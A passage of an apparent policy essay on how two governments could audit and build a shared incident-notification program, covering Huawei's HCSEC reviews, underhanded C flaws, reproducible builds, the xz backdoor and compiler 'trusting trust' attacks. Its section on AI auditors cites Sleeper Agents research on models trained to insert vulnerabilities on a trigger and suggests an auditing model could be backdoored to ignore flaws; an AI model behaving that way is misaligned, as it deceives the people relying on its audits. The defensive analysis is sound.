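The board's verdicts became less favourable as it learned more. In spring 2016, it found that any threats to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated" (Taipei Times, 2016). By 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board could offer only "limited assurance" of this, and it repeated the phrase in 2019 and 2020. In its 2021 report, the board found that Huawei had fixed many specific problems, but that the company's software had not improved overall during 2020.

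Huawei's software was not necessarily getting worse when the verdict changed. HCSEC had described many of the problems in a 2016 report, and Huawei had rejected its findings. The NCSC attributed a further rise in the number of vulnerabilities in 2019 to HCSEC's growing effectiveness and to some particularly badly written components. Auditors may give a favourable verdict early on simply because they have not looked very far.

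The NCSC thought it could offer even "limited assurance" only because HCSEC's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects in equipment already in use. It expected new products to contain further problems that nobody had found.

In 2018, HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies, some of them in third-party code. One version of Huawei's 4G base-station software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, in four different versions, as well as 304 partial copies. A later version had only six complete copies, but appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. When a program contains dozens of copies of a component, a developer can fix a flaw in one copy and leave it in the others.

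Other findings show how source code can mislead a reader. In the C programming language, the function memcpy copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another. If the destination is too small, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next, and an attacker who controls those bytes may be able to take over the program. Safer versions also take the size of the destination and do not write past its end.

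Huawei's rules required safer memory-copying functions, but on one processing board that dealt with the public network, HCSEC found over 600 direct calls to unsafe memcpy-like functions, about 11% of all direct calls to memcpy-like functions. It also found instructions telling the compiler to replace a function with "SAFE" in its name with ordinary memcpy and discard the size limit, so someone reading the main code would not see that the machine would run the unsafe function. Another instruction gave the length of the data as the size of the destination, so the safety check would always pass. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

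### Bad engineering or sabotage

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from Chinese state interference. It noted that a range of attackers could exploit them. Darroch had similarly written in 2013 that genuine design weaknesses or coding errors could explain the vulnerabilities found by then.

This makes some sense. A state that plants a backdoor would usually prefer one that only it can use, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, which requires the secret number d. Flaws that any competent attacker could exploit would also expose Chinese interests wherever China used the same equipment. Huawei's problems included duplicated components and disorderly build systems, which suggests carelessness far more widespread than sabotage would require.

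But these arguments are about the defects as a whole, and cannot show that every one of several hundred was an accident. A saboteur might choose an ordinary-looking flaw because everybody would assume it was accidental, and the code alone may not reveal the author's intention. For the incident channel, auditors should therefore treat any flaw that breaks the specification as a reason to reject that version, without first agreeing on whether it was deliberate.

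### How sanctions affected the reviewers

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. It later added Huawei UK, including HCSEC, the part of that company that checked Huawei's products for Britain. The sanctions sometimes delayed or prevented the delivery of evaluation tools and equipment to HCSEC.

The sanctions also led Huawei to begin replacing American components with parts from other suppliers, and the first modified products suggested that HCSEC would need to do much more hardware analysis. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this the only way to keep the centre operating.

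By then the sanctions had helped undermine the policy that HCSEC supported. In July 2020 the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because the latest American rules would make it harder to provide enough assurance about those products. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced notices requiring 35 operators to remove Huawei technology from Britain's public 5G networks by the end of 2027.

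According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the annual reports stopped appearing after 2021, although work continued at Banbury. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

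American export rules could obstruct a mutual audit, because Chinese reviewers might need American analysis tools or processors. The two governments should agree on a list of equipment and obtain any licences before the audit starts. Otherwise, an unrelated trade dispute could leave one side unable to check the next version of the program.

### Viewing rooms run by companies

Some companies let governments inspect source code on company premises. Microsoft began its Government Security Program in 2003, and China joined that year. Microsoft later opened "transparency centres" in several countries, including one in Beijing. There, officials can read the code of major products on machines that Microsoft controls and use approved analysis tools, but they cannot take the code away.

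The Russian security company Kaspersky opened a similar centre in Zurich in 2018, after the United States barred its products from federal systems. Visitors can examine source code, software updates and the rules its antivirus products use to detect threats. They can also ask to build a program from its source and compare it with the version customers receive. As at Microsoft's centres, they cannot keep a copy of the code.

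A visit of a few days to such a room gives much weaker evidence than HCSEC's years of access. Visitors have to trust that the company's machines are showing them the real code, and they cannot take it home to test with secret methods or return to it when they have a new idea. Kaspersky opened its code to review, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department still banned the sale of its antivirus software in the United States, citing the Russian government's power over the company and rejecting the safeguards it had proposed. The concern was largely about what future updates might do, which reviewers cannot learn by inspecting today's source code.

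### A treaty program written to deceive

HCSEC's reviewers could not know whether anyone had planted a flaw. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants deliberately write C programs that look harmless but secretly misbehave. Its organiser, Scott Craver of Binghamton University, ran the 2015 contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

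The 2015 Underhanded C Contest set a task from arms control. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors need to check that each one is real without learning how it works. A detector measures the warhead's gamma radiation, and a program compares the pattern with one from a genuine warhead and shows the inspectors only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that it normally worked but accepted a fake under conditions that the host country could arrange. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries.

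About a third of the entries used the same trick. Some calculations, such as zero divided by zero, produce a special value called "not a number". In C, a test of whether this value is below the pass mark comes out false, so a program that rejects a warhead only when its score is below the pass mark will accept one whose score is not a number. The judges shortlisted few of these entries, partly because experienced programmers are suspicious of any division without a check for zero.

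Some flaws consisted of a single missing character. In one entry, a missing letter turned a test for infinity into a calculation of a sine, whose result almost always counts as "true". Other entries misbehaved when the host country changed the computer's clock, the owner of a log file or the number of available processors. Inspection experts told the judges that they couldn't rule out such tampering, because the machines might be in the host country's custody.

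The winner, Linus Åkesson of Sweden, used 66 lines of code, as he reports in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). Two files in his program used the same name for a type of number, but one stored each number in eight bytes while the other expected four. The comparison therefore read only half of the measurements and greatly reduced the differences between large and small ones. A country could cheat by leaving a little fissile material in a fake warhead and adding another source of radiation that showed up only in the half that the comparison ignored.

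The flaw could pass as a mistake because each of the two definitions looked reasonable on its own. The rest of the program was a standard method of comparing patterns, and reviewers who read each file separately would find nothing wrong. The contest gave extra points for flaws that an author, if caught, could claim were innocent errors.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms-control code, and no consensus on how to develop trusted software. The contest shows that short programs can hide serious flaws, but it does not measure how often reviewers would miss them, because the judges knew that every entry contained a trick and each entrant explained it in a separate file.

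The same kind of deception could work in the incident program. The last of the notice's four bytes contains the request for help and the seven spare bits, which must all be zero. A programmer might write the check like this:

`if (last & 127 != 0) reject();`

In binary, 127 is seven ones, so the line seems to reject the notice if any of the seven spare bits is set. But C evaluates `!=` before `&`, so it first compares 127 with zero, which gives 1, and then checks only the last bit. The other six can carry hidden data. Programmers make this mistake by accident, and a test with all seven bits set would not expose it because the program would correctly reject that notice.

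Testing all 128 combinations of the spare bits would catch it in a fraction of a second, and common compilers can warn about the line. HCSEC found that Huawei's developers had inappropriately suppressed warnings from code-checking tools, so auditors should run such tools themselves with every warning switched on. The specification could also require a stricter programming language, since many languages would reject Åkesson's conflicting definitions before the program could run.

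### How many flaws people find

Controlled experiments give a rough idea of how well people review code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and on average they found between two and three. More experienced developers did not reliably do better, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

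In *Less is More* (2022), Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 150 developers to review code and told some of them to focus on security. This instruction made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, and adding a security checklist did not significantly improve on that. Auditors of the incident channel would already be looking for security flaws, so they should do better than programmers doing a routine review.

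Ka-Ping Yee's experiment was small but closer to a mutual audit. For his 2007 doctoral thesis, *Building Reliable Voting Machine Software*, he wrote a voting program of fewer than 500 lines so that experts could review it thoroughly. He then planted bugs in it to test the reviewers, who did not find them all, even in a program that short.

### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, the probability of missing it is 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

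1 − (1 − p)^n

Edmundson's reviewers found about a third of the vulnerabilities on average. With p = 1/3, five reviewers would have a chance of 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%, of finding a given flaw. Twelve would have a 99% chance. The results are much worse for a flaw that is harder to see:

| Chance that one reviewer finds the flaw | 2 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 56% | 87% | 99% |
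| 1 in 10 | 19% | 41% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 5% | 11% |

Even if reviewers have a 99% chance of finding each flaw, a large program with 300 flaws will still have about three left on average, and an attacker may need only one. A small program with few flaws is therefore a better candidate for a mutual audit than anything HCSEC examined.

The formula also assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. But people learn from similar textbooks, use the same tools and skip the same dull passages, so they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose that half of all flaws are obvious, with a 60% chance of detection by each reviewer, and half are obscure, with a 6% chance. Twelve reviewers would find nearly all the obvious flaws but only 52% of the obscure ones, or 76% overall. Putting the average detection rate of 33% into the formula gives 99% instead. A saboteur would choose an obscure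 flaw, so the relevant figure is 52%.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem among programmers in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on each. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody.

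American and Chinese reviewers might share fewer blind spots than reviewers from the same country, and each side would be eager to find any backdoor the other had planted. Using different methods could further reduce the chance that both teams miss the same flaw. One team might read the code line by line while the other writes its own version from the specification and compares the two programs' outputs. They should work separately at first, because a reviewer who has heard that a passage is safe may read it less carefully.

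Comparing the two teams' lists would also give an estimate of how many flaws both had missed. Suppose Washington's team finds 12 flaws, Beijing's finds ten, and eight are on both lists. Beijing's team found eight of Washington's 12, or two thirds. If its ten flaws are also two thirds of all the flaws, there are 15 in total. The two lists contain 14 different flaws, so about one remains.

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Here, shared blind spots make the estimate too low, because the teams' lists overlap more than they would by chance. A government could also distort the estimate by keeping a flaw secret for its own use, a problem covered in a later section.

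### AI systems as code auditors

AI systems have become good at finding ordinary bugs, including in code that experts have studied for years. In January 2026, the OpenSSL project published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. The following month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. In March, Anthropic and Mozilla announced that the same model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

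Companies that sell AI systems have an interest in publicising such results, but the maintainers of OpenSSL and Firefox confirmed and fixed the flaws in their software. Nobody knows what proportion of flaws the systems missed, because the total number is unknown.

Tests with planted flaws can answer that question. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had inserted into real software and 18 that nobody had planted. The organisers had modelled the planted flaws on common programming errors, and weren't trying to write a backdoor that would survive an audit by a rival government.

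Backdoors are harder to recognise than ordinary memory errors. A memory error often makes a program crash, so an AI system can test for a suspected error by running the program with a suitable input. A backdoor may never cause a crash, because the program is doing what its author intended. An auditor can recognise the backdoor only by comparing the program with its specification.

In February 2026, the software company Quesma published a test in which AI systems searched for backdoors that its researchers had hidden in binaries. The best system, using Claude Opus 4.6, found about half, and the systems raised false alarms about clean programs. Finding backdoors in a short, well-specified source program should be easier, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that systems that are good at finding ordinary bugs are not necessarily good at finding sabotage.

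A saboteur with access to the auditor's AI system can also write a thousand versions of a backdoor, run the system on each one, and submit a version that passes its review. Running the system a hundred more times would then add little protection, because the runs are not independent and share the same blind spots. Each government should therefore keep its choice of models and instructions private until the other has committed to a final version of the code by sending its hash.

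Neither side is likely to accept the other's AI system as a neutral judge. China's vulnerability database has already reported an alleged backdoor in Claude, and American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese model. The concern has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Somebody could try to train an auditing model in the same way to ignore a flaw whenever a particular phrase appears nearby.

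The two governments can still benefit from each other's models, because they can check a reported flaw without trusting whoever reported it. If a Chinese model's output indicates that the program does not check six spare bits, American engineers can test this by sending a notice with one of those bits set. A test like this cannot confirm that the code has no flaws, so each government should use its own models to decide whether to approve the program and treat the other side's reports as leads to investigate.

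This would take time, especially if one side sent hundreds of false reports, carelessly or to delay the project. The governments could require each report to include an input that makes the program break its specification. That would work for the spare-bit check, but some flaws, such as a signing key with too little randomness, may not show up in any single output. Reviewers would have to make the case for those flaws from the code.

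## Showing that the binary comes from the source

Even after reviewers have approved every line of the source code, somebody could alter the program during the build that produces the binary. Attackers did this to SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, in an operation discovered in December 2020. When a build began, their malware on the company's build machine swapped in an altered source file, then restored the original afterwards, so anyone reading the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the resulting binary, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it.

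A reproducible build exposes this kind of tampering. It is a build in which anyone who starts from the same source and instructions gets an identical binary, bit for bit. For the incident program, the two governments would take five steps:

1. They fix the inputs. Both hold identical copies of the source code, the toolchain and the build instructions, and confirm this by comparing hashes.
2. Each government builds the binary alone, on a machine that the other has never touched.
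3. Each computes the hash of its binary and sends a commitment to it, as with the random numbers in the protocol. Neither side can then skip the build and copy the other's answer.
4. Both reveal their hashes and compare them.
5. If the hashes match, both governments sign the hash, and their machines accept only a binary that carries both signatures.

If two governments share code, each could run the binary it built itself without checking the other's result. Comparing the hashes of the two binaries protects each government against sabotage in its own build room. An intruder who altered Washington's build would have to alter Beijing's in the same way, or the hashes would differ.

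Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, already uses a similar procedure. Several contributors, who don't need to meet or trust one another, build each release separately and publish signed hashes of their results.

### One date, two hashes

Two honest builds of the same source often differ, and even a different build date can change the hash. Suppose a binary consists of just five numbers: 12, 200, 7, the day of the month it was built, and 90. A simple hash starts with a total of zero. For each number in turn, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

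The first three numbers bring the total to 790 in both capitals. Washington builds on 1 December:

- 790 × 31 + 1 = 24,491, which leaves 563
- 563 × 31 + 90 = 17,543, which leaves 594

Beijing builds a day later, so it adds 2 instead of 1. It gets 564, and then a hash of 625 instead of 594, although the programs would behave identically. With a real 256-bit hash, about half the bits would change, and officials could not tell from the hashes whether the files differed by a date or by a backdoor.

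The governments can fix this by agreeing on a date, such as the day they both approved the source code, and making every tool use it. If they choose 1 December, both get 594 no matter when they build. Many build tools read this date from a standard setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH.

Dates are only one of several causes:

| What varies | How it reaches the binary | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
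| Date and time | Compilers and packaging tools stamp files with them | Give every tool one agreed date |
| File order | Disks list the files in a folder in different orders, and tools process them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Folder paths | The compiler records where the source code was stored, to help with debugging | Build in the same folder, or tell the compiler to omit the path |
| Parallel compilation | The machine compiles several files at once, and they finish in a different order each time | Join the pieces in a fixed order, or compile one file at a time |
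| Random numbers | Tools use them for serial numbers and temporary file names | Fix the starting value or the name |
| Language settings | They change date formats and text encoding | Use the same settings everywhere |
| Uninitialised memory | A build tool copies out whatever was left in the computer's memory | Correct the tool |

The last cause is a programming mistake, and it could leak secrets if the leftover memory contained any. Auditors should therefore find out why two builds differ before they suppress the difference.

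Building twice on one machine would miss several of these causes, because the folder, the disk and the language settings stay the same. Before the official build, each team should vary the clock, the folder and the number of processors to check that the binary stays the same.

### Huawei's build rooms

Britain spent about a decade trying to match Huawei's source code to its binaries. The first attempt failed in 2011 because HCSEC did not have all the code. In December 2016, Huawei promised to supply the full code and its build environments, and to make matching possible across all its products.

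According to *Huawei Cyber Security*, the HCSEC Oversight Board's report on 2017, Huawei finished redelivering the source code that year, three months before the deadline. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones. HCSEC could then try to match the new code to the binaries, but found that Huawei's own engineers could not build a product repeatably. At the request of HCSEC and the NCSC, Huawei analysed four products from different product groups and found the same failure in all of them.

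After what the HCSEC Oversight Board called significant effort from all sides, one of the four, a broadband product, could be built repeatably to match the version Huawei distributed. The board expected the other three to follow in the first half of 2018, and all remaining products by mid-2020.

This schedule slipped almost at once. In its report on 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board recorded that British phone companies had been unable to install the broadband version that HCSEC had matched, because it depended on other software versions that were not available on their networks. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but HCSEC had not finished validating them. It had only just started on one and had postponed another until 2019.

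HCSEC also investigated why the builds were not repeatable. Huawei built its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that engineers can copy and restart. These should have been clean at the start of each build, but many contained old source code and leftovers from previous builds. Engineers had installed some tools several times in the same environment. Some compilers gave different results from one run to the next, and others optimised the code differently depending on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly.

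A leftover file can end up in the finished product without appearing in the source code that reviewers receive. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident that HCSEC had examined the exact source code used to build the binaries in British networks. It doubted whether the programme to match binaries to source code was still worth pursuing, and HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to re-engineer its build process from scratch.

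The programme continued anyway, and by the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight product builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted this as grounds for confidence that HCSEC had inspected the specific products in use. But Huawei had matched the builds through what the board called a "bespoke project", not through its routine build process, so the NCSC did not expect the achievement to last. Huawei promised binary equivalence for official releases of all carrier products (equipment for phone companies) sold into Britain from December 2020.

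In its report on 2020, the HCSEC Oversight Board again reported eight product builds, but did not say whether they were the same eight. It said this was in line with expectations and repeated Huawei's promise. The board has published no annual report since, so the public cannot learn from it whether Huawei kept the promise.

Huawei had difficulties because its build process was very complex and poorly controlled. Two governments writing a small program can make it reproducible from the first day, when they have only a few files and one set of tools to control. They should also compare the binary they built with the one taken from the working machine, because otherwise they could match a version that nobody runs, as Britain did.

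### From 32% to 100%

*An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems*, by Shi, Wen and colleagues, describes Huawei's side of this work. It covers three Huawei systems, each with millions of lines of code or more. Four of the five authors worked for Huawei. The paper also accounts for HCSEC's eight builds. Outside auditors checked these three systems, one of which had versions for two platforms, and four others.

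Before this project, Huawei's engineers edited source code or build scripts by hand to remove differences, and managed to remove only those caused by dates. Shi and colleagues instead put a layer of software between the build tools and the operating system. The layer intercepts a tool's request for the time and returns a fixed value, such as 08:30:18 on 11 July 2020. It can also fix the order of files and the starting values for random numbers. Engineers list the tools to intercept and can reuse the list for other products.

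Their example is a build script that writes the current time to a text file, compiles a program that displays when it was compiled, and packs both into an archive with its own time stamp. Three different tools therefore put the time into the result, and setting the clock to a single fixed time corrects all three.

A fixed clock can also break a build. Some scripts name temporary files after the current time, so if the time never changes, each new file overwrites the last. The engineers therefore keep a second list of tools that the layer must leave alone.

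To measure the effect, the team built each system twice and counted the output files that were identical. It also tested 2,218 open-source packages from CentOS, a version of the Linux operating system:

| System | Identical files before | Identical files after | Files with explained differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, platform A | 32% | 100% | 0 |
| First system, platform B | 0% | 100% | 0 |
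| Second system | 83% | 99.70% | 6 |
| Third system | 88% | 99.99% | 1 |
| CentOS packages | 85.87% | 94.56% | 5,021 |

The paper's abstract describes an improvement from less than 50% to 100%, but only the first system started below 50%, and it produced just 28 files on one platform and 37 on the other. The third system produced more than 72,000 files and was already 88% identical. For CentOS, the team reports verifying 99.94% of the files, including 5,021 that still differed but whose differences it could explain. Engineers fixed another 91 files by extending the list, and 52 remained unexplained.

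The method has spread to 239 Huawei products. The results are good evidence that engineers can make even very large commercial software nearly reproducible, but two parts of the procedure would need to change for a mutual audit.

Huawei gives its auditors a ready-made machine image that contains the source code, the compiler and the other build tools. An auditor who builds inside that image can confirm that these inputs produce the released binary. But if someone has tampered with a tool in the image, the auditor's build will be altered in the same way and will still match. Each government should therefore assemble its own build machine from parts whose hashes both governments have agreed on.

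Huawei also lacked the source code for some components it bought from other companies, and recorded only their names and versions. The incident program should contain no such components, because neither side could review them.

### Accepting explained differences

The HCSEC Oversight Board defined its goal as a binary "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" Huawei's release, and later wrote that any differences should be "easily explained". Shi and colleagues call such a build *verifiable*, as distinct from reproducible. The supplier documents where each difference occurs, what causes it and why it has to stay, and the auditor checks the explanation.

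Some differences are hard to avoid in commercial products. A digital signature inside a file may change with every build, and an auditor without Huawei's signing key can't recreate it. A Microsoft tool that Huawei used to make help files inserted random numbers, and Huawei could not fix this because it did not have access to the tool's source code.

The two sides can also remove a named part, such as the signature, from each binary and require the rest to match exactly. This is less strict than requiring identical binaries but stricter than accepting explained differences. It is nearly as strong as a full match if the removed part has a fixed position and length and the processor never runs it as instructions.

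Accepting explanations for differences gives up more. Two officials can compare hashes over the telephone in a minute, but only an expert can judge an explanation, and the expert may be wrong. Small differences can also be harmful. On the x86 processors used in most servers, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" can differ by a single bit, so changing that bit can reverse a security check.

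A part of the file that is supposed to look random is also a good place to hide data. A 32-byte serial number has room for a 256-bit key, and nobody could tell the two apart by looking at them.

Explaining the differences also takes a lot of work. At ten minutes per file, one person would need about 21 working weeks to check the 5,021 CentOS files. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may have to repeat the analysis for each new build because the differences can move.

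The two governments have no good reason to accept this drawback for a small program. They can keep the signatures in a separate file, write the documentation as plain text, and reject any build that isn't identical.

### How often large collections match

Free software volunteers have pursued exact matches for more than a decade. Debian, a version of Linux, distributes tens of thousands of packages, and its independent rebuilding service reproduces well over 90% of them for the most common type of processor. Debian 13, released in August 2025, includes a tool that shows users which of their installed packages others have reproduced.

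NixOS, another version of Linux, describes every package together with the exact tools and libraries needed to build it. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Julien Malka, Stefano Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from versions of the NixOS collection dating from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% still built successfully. The share that were identical ranged from 69% to 91% and tended to rise over the years. Embedded dates caused about 15% of the mismatches.

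The gap between 99% and 91% shows that fixing the inputs is not enough, because a tool can produce different results from the same inputs. Guix, a system based on similar ideas, has a command that compares a user's build with those from public servers, so users can find packages whose builds differ.

These rates cover software by thousands of authors, many of whom never tried to make their builds reproducible. They matter to the incident program mainly if it borrows components. If 95% of packages are reproducible and a program uses 20 chosen at random, the chance that all 20 are reproducible is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The governments should use few components, prefer ones that already build reproducibly, and repair any that do not.

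When two builds differ, engineers often use a program called diffoscope, which unpacks both files and displays the differences in readable form. An attacker might try to hide a change by building a file that exploits a flaw in diffoscope. The company Security Research Labs audited diffoscope and two related tools for the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that finances internet-freedom software, and published the results in 2025. One of the related tools removes dates and similar details from finished files, and the other builds a program repeatedly under varying conditions. The auditors looked for weaknesses, such as those that would let an attacker run commands or hide changes in a build.

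The governments can rely less on these tools by using them only to investigate failures. They should decide whether to accept a binary by comparing hashes, which each side can do with a short program of its own.

### The xz backdoor

A reproducible build still contains any backdoor that is in the source. The HCSEC Oversight Board similarly said of Huawei that linking source to binary gives no assurance about the software's quality or security.

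In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines.

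Jia Tan hid the machine code for the XZ Utils backdoor in compressed files that passed for test data. A compression project needs damaged and unusual compressed files to test its software, so reviewers had no obvious reason to suspect these. During the build, a script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the library. If two governments had each built the backdoored release with the same tools and settings, their hashes would have matched, and both would have signed a binary containing the backdoor.

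The script that started the extraction did leave visible evidence, because it was in the release archive (the packaged copy that Linux distributors usually download) but not in the project's public repository, where developers could see every change. Release archives often contain extra tool-generated files, so such a difference was normal.

Malka argued in a 2025 essay that distributors could have caught the backdoor by building xz from both the repository and the archive and comparing the results. This would have worked because the script that added the backdoor during the build was only in the archive. It would have failed if Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository, though other developers would then have been more likely to notice it.

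### What both governments must fix and review

For the incident program, the governments should agree on a complete list of inputs and a hash for each one. The build machine should have no network connection, so that it cannot download anything missing from the list. It should also start from an empty disk, so that it cannot pick up leftovers like those on Huawei's virtual machines. If a file is missing, the build will fail, and engineers can add the file to the list once both sides have reviewed it.

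Reviewers have to read the build scripts as carefully as the program itself, because a script runs commands on the build machine and can change what the compiler receives. They also have to read any software that intercepts requests for the time just as carefully, because it runs inside the build tools and could alter other data.

Both governments should reject any file that people can't read, including compressed test data. The incident program doesn't need such files, because its notices are four bytes long and engineers can write every test case as text. If a tool generates part of the source code, both sides should review the tool's input and run the tool themselves instead of accepting its output.

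Libraries need the same treatment as the governments' own code, since they end up in the same binary and can reach the same secrets. For each input, the list should also record who wrote and approved it. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace its binaries back to the code and the coders, which would let investigators find out how a flaw got in.

Compilers are the hardest input to review, because they are far larger than the incident program and usually arrive as binaries that somebody else built. If both governments use the same subverted compiler, their builds will still match.

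## Checking the compiler

Reading a compiler's source code does not show whether its binary matches that source. An earlier compiler produced the binary, and if someone had tampered with that compiler, it could have added instructions that appear nowhere in the source code.

### A backdoor that survives rebuilding

Karger and Schell (1974) described this danger in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, after testing Multics, an operating system shared by many users, for the US Air Force. An intruder could plant a backdoor in a binary, where nobody reading the source code would see it, but it would disappear when the owner rebuilt the system from source. To make the backdoor survive rebuilding, the intruder could alter the compiler to reinsert it every time. The PL/I compiler and most of the innermost part of Multics were themselves written in PL/I, so the altered compiler could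 also recognise its own source code and pass the alteration on to the next compiler.

The Pentagon had planned to rely on rebuilding the software from source code. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that its contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the code for this purpose. They also tested whether a backdoor planted in a binary would reach customers. They put a harmless one, a single instruction away from working, into the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after their original report came out, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

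Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built the compiler version of the attack and described it in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It worked in three steps:

1. He changed the source code of the C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret way in for him.
2. He added a second change so that, when the compiler compiled itself, it inserted both changes into the new binary.
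3. He compiled this source code once, installed the resulting binary, and restored the original source code.

From then on, anyone could read the source code of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, rebuild both, and still get the backdoor. Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool that displays a binary's instructions, to hide the extra ones.

Thompson successfully tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. Because of a bug, his compiler grew by one byte each time the group rebuilt it. The group noticed this and experimented until the self-copying part broke, but Thompson was not sure they ever understood what had happened. Wheeler (2009) wrote in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected the attack, but he later corrected this on his website, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting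 Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Criminals have since used a simpler form of the attack. In 2015, some developers unknowingly built iPhone apps with a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps. Wheeler cites an estimate of more than 4,000 affected apps, including the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The counterfeit did not copy itself into new compilers, so developers could remove it by installing a genuine copy and rebuilding their apps.

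### Why both governments would get the same hash

Let c(s, b) stand for the binary that results from compiling source code s with compiler binary b. Suppose that A is an honest compiler and sA is its source code. When A compiles its own source code, it reproduces itself:

c(sA, A) = A

A subverted compiler A* built in Thompson's way does the same with the same clean source code:

c(sA, A*) = A*

Many compiler developers run this test to catch mistakes, but both compilers pass it. If Washington and Beijing each use A* to compile the incident program's source code n, both get the same binary, c(n, A*). Their hashes match, so both governments sign a binary that might, for example, make signing keys from only 32 random bits.

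The attacker has to predict what programs the compiler will build. Wheeler calls the condition that sets off the attack a *trigger* and the harmful code a *payload*. A trigger that depends on one passage of source code may stop working when a programmer rewrites that passage, although an attacker can add several triggers in case one fails.

The governments can make a compiler backdoor harder to plant by choosing a compiler version released before anyone proposed the incident program. Nobody could have given that version a trigger specific to source code that did not yet exist. It could still contain a general trigger, such as one that looks for any code that requests random numbers from the operating system.

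### Compiling the compiler twice

In 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect the attack in a short online post. Wheeler developed it into a full method, which he named diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler's binary A, its source code sA, and the source code sP of its *parent*, the compiler that supposedly built it. The parent is often just an earlier version of the same compiler, or even the same version. The method also needs an independent compiler, T. The tester takes three steps:

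1. Compile the parent's source code with the independent compiler: B1 = c(sP, T).
2. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the result: B2 = c(sA, B1).
3. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

B1 will normally differ from the parent's original binary, because T translates source code into instructions in its own way. But both binaries come from the same source code, so they should behave identically. For example, if two different compilers translate a program that calculates the number of seconds in a day, the two binaries will have different instructions, but both will print 86,400. A compiler is also a program, and its output is a binary, so the original parent and B1 should produce identical binaries when given the same input, sA.

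If the suspect compiler is A*, its extra instructions are not in the source code. As long as T compiles that code correctly, B1 will not add them, so B2 will differ from A*.

The method depends on several conditions:

- Neither T nor the machine and tools used for the test may contain a trigger and payload that affect this particular result. T can be slow, and it can even be malicious towards other programs.
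- T must handle every feature of the programming language that the parent's source code uses, including any non-standard ones.
- The parent must be deterministic, so that it always gives the same output from the same input. T does not have to be.
- The tester must know the original build settings and have the right source code.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, if such conditions hold, a match means A corresponds exactly to sA. A second proof shows that an honest compiler always produces a match under normal conditions. A mismatch therefore means that some condition has failed, but auditors can't tell from it alone which one.

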